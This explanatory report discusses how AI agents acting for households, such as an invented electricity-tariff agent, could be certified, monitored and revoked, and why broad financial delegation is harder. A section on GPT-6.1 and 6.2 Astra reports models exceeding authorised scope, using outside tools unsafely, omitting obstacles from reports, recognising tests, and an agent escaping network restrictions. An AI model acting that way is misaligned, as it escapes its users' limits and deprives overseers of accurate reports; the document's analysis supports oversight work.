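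*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of the NIST centre NCCoE, announces a summary of the responses and invites further comments on a rolling basis. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the page uses where the February paper has "AI". The centre has not decided whether to build a demonstration or produce something else, so a certifier can't yet test an agent against a finished NIST standard for delegation.

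U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on the same subject, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051), on 21 July 2026. The official entry lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill was referred to the Senate commerce committee (U.S. Senate, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the bill is pending there and expects it to change in committee.

The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would let people appoint a "custodial user agent" to act for them on large online platforms. It defines this agent as software that a user authorises to act "in a transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Under the draft, a large platform is one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, so an ordinary electricity supplier would probably not count as one.

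A custodial user agent would have to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense, protect the user's data and keep real-time records of its actions. The provider's terms of service couldn't remove these duties. Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could remove those that broke the rules.

Certification by a body that the FTC recognises would create a rebuttable presumption that the agent meets its duties, so anyone who claimed otherwise would need evidence to overcome it. Those duties include meeting the user's reasonable expectations. An agent tested only on security and record-keeping would therefore also be presumed faithful to its user, even though the certifier had not measured that. The FTC should therefore recognise only certifiers that test how agents choose.

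The draft's independence rule is also weak. It excludes a certifier if a single provider or platform owns it, controls it, or supplies most of its revenue. A certifier with ten clients of equal size would qualify and could still compete for their business by being lenient.

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user or who pays for an unauthorised purchase. It also doesn't cover an agent that controls the user's browser and deals with a platform as if it were the user. The agent in the shirt example, which uses a borrowed login, could therefore fall outside the system of separate access and revocation that the bill would create.

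### What the certificate should state

A certificate is useful only if a reader can see exactly what the certifier tested. Every entry below is invented.

| What the certificate states | Entry for the invented tariff agent |
|---|---|
| Agent and model | Tariff agent 3.2, running on one named version of a language model |
| Tools | Supplier price feed, licence register, the household's meter account, software that checks and signs contracts |
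| Domain | The permitted actions, limits and "ask first" rules in a published specification |
| Population tested | 2,995 households, one switch each, plus a separate test with 299 households that depend on medical equipment |
| Severe errors | None in either test; with 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 1,000 switches overall and 1 in 100 for households with medical equipment |
| Match with households' own choices | 75%, compared with 70% for a prediction from demographic facts and 85% when households repeated their own choices |
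| Deferral | Decides 60% of cases itself and picks the wrong tariff in 0.5% of those |
| Loyalty | Saves households £13 a year less than a reference program; provider takes no payment that depends on the supplier chosen |
| Expiry | 12 months after signing, unless the certifier suspends it earlier |
| Legal warning | Certification does not make the provider a fiduciary |

A household needs most of this in plain language. A supplier mainly needs the version, the domain and the current status, in a form its software can read from a public register.

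The supplier also needs proof that the agent contacting it is the certified version. Otherwise a provider could get a careful agent certified and then run a cheaper one. Project Deal suggests that households might not notice the substitution. The provider could sign each request with a key reserved for version 3.2, and the certifier could make unannounced checks that the key and the software still match.

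### What suspends the certificate or ends it

The certificate doesn't cover a new model version, even one with higher average scores, because it may fail on cases the old one got right. The old version can stay certified for as long as the provider keeps using it. Since many providers rent their models from another company, the certifier should ask for a contract that fixes the version and requires that company to give notice before withdrawing it.

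The certificate also doesn't cover new tools and permissions. If the tariff agent gains access to the household's email, it may start acting on kinds of messages that testers never showed it.

A change in the market may require suspending only part of the certificate. If suppliers introduce a tariff that changes price every half hour, the agent can refer those offers to the household until the certifier has tested the agent on such tariffs. But if these tariffs replace most of the old ones, the original test population no longer represents the agent's work, and the certifier has to repeat the test.

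A change in a person's circumstances usually affects only their household's authorisation, not the certificate. When somebody moves house, buys an electric car or brings home a ventilator, the agent should stop relying on the household's earlier answers. The household should confirm its details before every switch, and either renew or withdraw its mandate.

#### A precedent from medical devices

Full recertification after every small change would discourage providers from fixing faults. Medical-device regulators have faced the same problem. In the United States, a device maker normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, so that the maker can carry out the changes in the plan without a new application.

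Under FDA guidance, a plan for changes to a device that uses AI should describe the intended changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their benefits and risks. The device has to keep its intended use, and changes outside the plan may need a new application.

The tariff agent's certificate could include a similar plan. It might allow the provider to add a licensed supplier to the price feed after automatic tests, or to reword a question after checking that households still understand it. It shouldn't allow longer contracts, new kinds of action or a higher exit-fee cap, because these all change the domain.

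An update to a newer version of the same model is a harder case. The plan could permit it if the new version passes a full set of fresh cases that only the certifier holds, including the separate test for households with medical equipment. The certifier must also count failed attempts. An agent exactly at the severe-error limit has about a 5% chance of passing the main test, but if a provider submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A provider whose version fails should therefore have to explain what it has changed before trying again, and meet a stricter limit at the next attempt.

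### A monitoring rule for the tariff agent

Suppose the tariff agent now makes 2,000 switches a month. At its certified limit of one severe error in 1,000 switches, it would make two severe errors a month on average. The certifier could make it a rule to investigate every severe error and to suspend the certificate if there are six or more in a month.

If errors occur independently, the number in a month roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each count from the average. The chance of reaching the threshold is then

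$$P(X \ge 6) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{5} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

Here $X$ is the number of severe errors in the month, $k$ is each count below the threshold, and $\lambda$ is the average number per month.

| True rate of severe errors | Average per month | Chance of suspension in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | Less than 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 (the limit) | 2 | 1.7% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 4 | 21% |
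| 5 in 1,000 | 10 | 93% |

The rule almost never stops a good agent and quickly stops one that has become much worse, but it is slow to catch a moderate decline. An agent whose rate of severe errors has risen to twice the limit has about an even chance of lasting three months, in which it would make around 12 of them. The certifier therefore has to investigate each severe error without waiting for the sixth.

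The table's figures also depend on somebody finding every error. If only half are found, an agent that makes ten severe errors a month will have five counted on average, and the chance of suspension drops from 93% to 38%. Complaints alone are therefore a poor basis for the rule. Software should compare every signed contract with the specification, and the certifier should contact a random sample of households to check what software can't, such as whether anyone uses a ventilator.

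Ordinary errors are more common, so they can give an earlier warning. The certified rate of wrong tariff choices is 0.5%, so reviewers who check 600 random switches a month should find about three. They would find eight or more in about 1% of months at the certified rate, but in about 68% of months if the rate had tripled. Finding eight could therefore trigger a retest, during which the agent would ask for approval before each switch.

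In a small service, severe errors would be too rare for a monthly count to reveal much. If 1,000 households each switched once a quarter, there would be about 333 switches a month, and an agent at the error limit would make one severe error every three months. A single severe error should therefore pause similar switches until the provider finds the cause. AIUC-1's quarterly retests could catch some faults between annual audits, but they don't replace checks on the agent's real decisions.

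### Revocation and incident reports

A household must be able to withdraw its mandate without giving a reason, and the withdrawal has to reach suppliers as well as the agent. Until suppliers know of it, apparent authority may still bind the household to a contract the agent signs. Technology Policy Institute (2026) found that some companies called for "machine-speed revocation" in their responses to a separate NIST request on agent security. Warner's June draft would have NIST identify or develop standards for communicating a revocation in real time.

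The supplier should check the household's mandate and the tariff agent's certificate immediately before signing. If either check fails or the register is offline, the supplier shouldn't sign, and the household keeps its existing contract. A short validity period limits the damage if a revocation message goes missing. Revocation can't undo a contract already in force, so the provider still needs a way to cancel it or compensate the household.

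The certifier can suspend the certificate for all households at once. An abrupt stop could leave a household without a contract if its old one is about to end. The order should therefore bar the agent from starting new switches and have a person take over each unfinished one, either completing it or restoring the old contract.

Incident reports help the certifier decide how widely to act. If an agent wrongly switches a household, the report should identify the agent version, the mandate, the information the agent had, the action it took and the resulting harm. It should also estimate how many other households the same fault could affect. The provider could report severe errors to the certifier within a day and later publish a summary without household details.

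Another Warner bill would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, modelled on aviation, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). Voluntary reports suit near misses, such as a contract that the checking software blocked, because people are more likely to admit mistakes when they don't expect a penalty. They work less well for severe errors, because a provider that reports one could lose its certificate while a rival that stays silent keeps its own. Certification should require providers to report severe errors, and any provider that conceals one should lose its certificate, even if the error alone would not have led to that.

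Before restoring a suspended certificate, the certifier should test the repaired agent on the case that went wrong, on new cases like it, and on a fresh sample from the whole domain, because the fix might cause new problems. For example, if the agent now asks more questions about medical equipment, households might stop reading them.

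## How open-ended delegation differs

Suppose the household that uses the hypothetical tariff agent likes the results and tells the agent to "run my household finances". It then becomes a finance agent that can pay bills, move savings, dispute charges, take out loans and sell the car.

The tariff agent's specification permits two actions, comparing tariffs and switching. A list for the finance agent would run to hundreds of actions and still omit some, such as claiming compensation for a cancelled flight. If its specification instead permitted it to "manage the household's money", a tester couldn't tell which actions were ruled out.

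The principal model also has less relevant evidence to work from. Forty past choices between tariffs are good evidence of which tariff a household would choose next, but poor evidence of whether it would lend £2,000 to a brother. In Peng and colleagues' test of digital twins, extra personal data likewise barely improved accuracy on unfamiliar subjects.

Nobody knows what population to draw test cases from. A tester could sample last year's bank records, but these show only what people did for themselves. The finance agent may try things that no household in the sample did. Its decisions also affect the choices it faces later. For example, a loan it takes out in March affects which bills it can pay in June.

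The list of severe errors can't be complete. The specification's writer might include a missed mortgage payment and a lapsed life-insurance policy but forget a pension withdrawal that triggers a large tax bill. A general definition, such as any loss above £500 or any payment the household can't reverse within 30 days, would cover many of the omissions. But it wouldn't cover an agent revealing one partner's counselling bills to the other.

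When the tariff agent is unsure, it can leave the existing contract in place. The finance agent has no such fallback, because ignoring a tax bill brings a penalty and paying it may empty the account that covers the rent. The household's goals can also conflict. It may want to clear a debt, save for a deposit and send a child on a school trip, but have enough money for only two of these. Until the household agrees which goals come first, a tester has no right answer to score the agent against.

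### The closure gap

Armesto and Kolb call a task closed to the extent that the conditions for a valid action are settled before the agent starts. The task is open to the extent that someone has to settle them along the way. The closure gap measures what is still unsettled, with a separate figure for each of the four contracts behind the delegation envelope (meaning, evidence, method and authority):

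$$\text{gap}_i = 1 - P(\text{contract } i \text{ is specific enough} \mid K, h)$$

$i$ is one of the four contracts, $K$ is all four as they currently stand, and $h$ is the interaction so far. A contract is specific enough if it settles what the agent needs to know for the kind of action it is considering. The gap is 0 if the contract is certainly specific enough and 1 if it certainly isn't.

Suppose the household tells the finance agent to "find £2,000 for the roof by March". The agent can read every account, so there might be a 90% chance that it has adequate evidence, which makes the gap in evidence 0.1. "Find" could mean save, borrow or sell something. If there is a 40% chance that the task is clear enough, the gap in meaning is 0.6. The obvious source of money is a savings account in one partner's name, so the gap in authority might be 0.8.

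The agent should look up missing evidence, ask about an unclear meaning, and seek approval when it lacks authority. Comparing more loan rates would close none of these gaps. Armesto and Kolb use the term "misclosure" for a competent answer that the agent has no valid basis for acting on. They expect that when the gaps are large, narrowing the largest one will help more than giving the model extra time to reason, but they have not tested this.

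In a bounded domain, whoever writes the specification fills most of its gaps in advance, and the certifier can check the result. An agent with open-ended authority has to notice and fill the gaps itself for each new task, so the certifier would have to test how well it does this. Armesto and Kolb suggest altering one contract at a time while keeping the request plausible. For example, a tester could replace a current policy document with an old one, or let the agent draft a payment but not send it.

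The tester can then measure escalation recall and escalation precision. Recall is the share of cases needing a question in which the agent asked before acting. Precision is the share of the agent's questions for which human review changed the outcome or confirmed that the agent needed approval. Both measures are useful for any proxy agent, but a high score covers only the kinds of gap the tester thought to create.

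### What makes a general power of attorney workable

People already grant broad authority to other people through a power of attorney, a document that authorises someone to act for them in legal or financial matters. A limited power names the act, such as selling one house while its owner is abroad. A general power covers most of a person's financial affairs without listing each decision. The tariff agent's authority resembles a limited power, while an instruction to run the household's finances resembles a general one.

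Even a general power of attorney has exceptions. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that many US states have adopted, the appointed person may create a trust or change the beneficiary of an insurance policy only if the document expressly allows it. A bounded domain permits only the acts it lists, whereas the Act restricts some dangerous acts and leaves most ordinary ones open. The Act can leave them open because these restrictions are not its only safeguard.

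| Support for broad authority | Person with a general power of attorney | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement in unlisted cases | The principal has often known the person for years | Varies with the task and can change with a new model version |
| Duties | The law requires loyalty, care and good faith | The software owes none, and the provider's duties are unsettled |
| Courts | Relatives can usually ask a court to review the person's conduct | A court can hear a claim against the provider |
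| Liability | The person may have to repay a loss | The provider pays, as far as its terms and the law require |
| Personal stake | Money, reputation and liberty | None |

These supports often fail with people. Relatives sometimes steal from the person they are supposed to protect, and a court may step in only after the money is gone. Software has no inheritance to gain and can keep a full record of its actions, but it lacks most of the supports in the table.

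Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes delegation as a trade-off between expertise and control, and proposes five conditions for it to be legitimate. The person must authorise the delegation, its scope must be limited, and the person must be able to reconstruct what the agent did and why. The person must also be able to challenge or stop the agent, and must keep the practical ability to supervise it.

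The last condition becomes harder to meet as authority widens. A household that delegates only its choice of tariff still pays its other bills and may notice an unusual one. After five years with the finance agent, nobody at home may know what the mortgage should cost, so the household would struggle to judge the agent or manage without it. The evidence for this is thin. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people that associated frequent use of AI tools with weaker critical thinking, but the survey didn't cover delegation to agents and can't show what caused the association.

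### The case for broad personal agents

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, argue for "avatars", persistent agents that represent a person's goals, values and constraints across tasks and over time. Their starting point is that delegating still takes effort. An agent can find and summarise documents for a research task, but the user has to clear up ambiguous aims, correct misreadings and decide whether the result is good enough. Constant approval requests add to this work and may not add much safety, since Anthropic's paid testers caught few dangerous commands.

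Narrow agents also miss anything outside their task. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a work trip clashes with a parent–teacher meeting that the user promised weeks earlier to attend. An avatar would look for a later departure, and would go back to the user if neither commitment could move. Similarly, the invented tariff agent could switch a household's tariff at a cost of £20 six weeks before the household moves out. The finance agent would also handle the tenancy, so it could know about the move without a special rule.

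A specification records someone's earlier judgement, made with less information than the agent may have when a case arises. A capable agent could therefore handle an unlisted case better by using its own judgement than by following the specification. For instance, if buying shares as instructed would take a portfolio past the user's chosen risk limit, Wu and colleagues want the agent to pause and ask. Refusing broad delegation also has a downside, particularly for people who are too ill or busy to supervise each task and whose bills go unpaid.

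Companies already sell agents that keep working between conversations. Wu and colleagues mention xAI's Grok Bot, Meta's Muse, Cue and OpenAI's dots, but add that users still set the goals and decide when consequential actions can go ahead.

#### An index that counts human effort

To compare such agents, Wu and colleagues propose the Agentic Oversight Index (AOI):

$$\text{AOI} = U - \lambda P, \qquad U = \tanh\left(\frac{V - C_{\text{sys}}}{s}\right)$$

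$V$ is the value the agent delivers, $C_{\text{sys}}$ is the cost of running it, and $s$ sets the scale for that kind of task. The function tanh compresses the net value into a score $U$ between −1 and 1. $P$ is the human effort of using and overseeing the agent, divided by the effort of doing the work without it. The effort of using and overseeing the agent can include the number of interventions, the time they take, the difficulty of the decisions and the burden of auditing. The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty for $P$.

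Suppose $s$ is £500 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. One finance agent is worth £500 a year after its running costs and needs 20% of the usual effort, so it scores 0.76 − 0.10 = 0.66. Another is worth £750 but needs 80% of the effort, so it scores 0.91 − 0.40 = 0.51. A busy household might well prefer the first, although a measure of savings alone would rank the second higher.

The index is much less useful for judging harm. Since $U$ can't fall below −1, a loss of £1,000 gives −0.96 and a loss of £50,000 gives −1.00. Averaging also makes rare, large losses hard to see. If an agent gains £500 for each of 999 households and loses £50,000 for one, its average gain is £449.50 and $U$ drops only from 0.76 to 0.72. An agent could also raise its score by asking fewer questions, as long as the evaluator doesn't notice the resulting mistakes.

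Wu and colleagues report no measurements with the index. They also define it over a known distribution of tasks, which open-ended delegation doesn't have. The index would work better as an extra line on a bounded certificate, next to the count of severe errors.

They suggest "agent insurance" to deal with losses. A provider might post collateral, or receive its fee only after someone verifies the work, and users could buy cover for specified failures. The policy would have to define failures that an investigator can verify. It is easy to verify that a tax payment was late, but not that lending money to a brother was a mistake, so the insurance would be least useful where the agent has the most discretion.

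### Measuring long tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates their 50% time horizons. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimates have grown quickly, which supports the argument that agents can take on broader work. But METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

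Sixteen hours is about two working days, while the consequences of a financial decision can take months to appear. A 50% success rate is also far below what a household needs. METR's warning means that no reliable measurement supports the claim that agents succeed at longer work, though it isn't evidence that they fail.

Testing the finance agent would also take far more work per case. A simulated tariff switch might take a minute and be independent of other households' switches. The finance agent's decisions depend on its earlier ones, so the natural test case is one household over a whole year. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one household in 1,000 suffers a severe error in a year, a tester would need 2,995 household-years without a severe error. Each would have to include realistic illnesses, job losses and family arguments.

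### What happened with GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in September.

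*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose its actions. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* (Digital Trends) adds that it sometimes used outside tools even when doing so could be unsafe. The model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance this persistence against staying within scope.

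This is a serious problem for the case for broad agents, because an agent that works unsupervised needs that persistence. A more capable model may be better at judging an unlisted case but worse at recognising that the decision isn't its to make. Supporters can fairly reply that the tests worked, since OpenAI found the problem and held the model back. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

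The replacement still has weaknesses that matter for delegation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If an agent behaves better in tests than in use, its certificate will be too favourable, which gives a certifier another reason to check real decisions after release.

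Results also depend on who runs the test and what situations it covers. The UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI's own tests had found Astra better at staying within scope. Both findings may be right, because the tests put the models in different situations. A developer's general claim that its model respects limits therefore can't replace tests in the domain the certificate covers.

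#### A general model inside a narrow product

The invented tariff agent may run on a general model with the same tendencies. If the household refuses a 24-month contract, an overly persistent model might look for another way to sign. Limits outside the model can prevent this, even when the model ignores its instructions. The checking software can keep the signing key and use it only with recorded consent. The provider can give the agent no web browser or email account, and let it spend only from an account that holds £50 for exit fees.

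Restrictions on an agent work only if engineers build them correctly. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. A finance agent could make many payments in that time.

Outside limits also can't be used to check whether the agent's report is complete or whether the agent picked the best of the permitted tariffs. And they give much more protection with a narrow product than with a broad one. A £50 account is enough for the tariff agent, but the finance agent needs access to enough money to pay the mortgage.

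### Widening authority by stages

Wu and colleagues describe four levels of autonomy. At the first, the agent automates fragments of a task. At the second, it runs longer workflows while the user makes the key decisions. At the third, it takes over routine decisions, with a few checkpoints. At the fourth, it runs a whole delegated domain while the user audits the results. The level can differ by domain, so an agent might switch tariffs on its own but only advise on mortgages.

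Armesto and Kolb list conditions that a recurring routine should meet before a system absorbs it instead of following written-out rules. The same conditions would also work for widening an agent's authority. The routine must be frequent and its rules stable. The agent must have followed those rules often enough to support a statistical claim, and must still follow them when a tester makes small changes. Someone must also be able to monitor the routine and reverse or contain its failures.

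Under these conditions, the tariff agent could reasonably move on to paying regular bills, and then to moving money between the household's own accounts. Each step would need a new specification and new tests. A certifier could estimate how much the growing list still leaves out. Suppose a random sample of 3,000 household financial tasks contains 240 that are each the only one of their kind in the sample. About 8% of future tasks (240/3,000) would then be of a kind missing from the sample, according to the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule for categories that haven't appeared yet.

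If the certifier tests every kind of task in the sample, a household with 25 monthly tasks would get roughly two questions a month about unlisted kinds. Many people would accept that, and they would get most of the convenience of a broad agent from a bounded one.

Staged widening works less well for rare decisions. A thousand households that each pay ten bills a month make 120,000 payments a year, although payments from one household aren't independent. If the same households remortgage every five years, they provide only 200 cases a year, so a certifier would need 15 years to collect 2,995. Remortgaging also has far larger consequences than paying a water bill. Success with listed tasks doesn't show how the agent handles unlisted ones, so replacing the list with "anything else we need" is a different kind of step from widening it in stages.

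### Why narrow certificates don't add up to a broad one

A household might try to get the same result by combining several certified agents. Suppose it has £900 in its current account and uses three agents. The savings agent must leave at least £500 in the account, so it moves £400 into savings. The bill agent may pay any bill that the balance covers, and pays £480. The tariff agent then pays a £50 exit fee, which is within its limit, and the account is £30 overdrawn even though every agent has followed its rules.

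Armesto and Kolb's separate condition for sequences is meant to prevent this, but none of the three certificates has such a rule for the others. Ten agents form 45 pairs to check, not counting problems that arise only among three or more agents.

Combining certificates can also lower statistical confidence. If each of ten certificates has 95% confidence, the confidence that all ten limits hold at once may be much lower. To guarantee 95% for the whole set, the certifier would need 99.5% for each agent, which takes about 5,300 error-free cases per agent instead of 2,995. Even then, the claim covers only the work the agents do separately.

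Somebody also has to decide which agent gets the last £50, and such decisions are much of what the household meant by running its finances. A certifier could test the three agents as one product, with a shared rule to set aside money for known bills before doing anything else. The product would need its own specification, list of severe errors and test cases, and adding a fourth agent would mean testing the combination again.
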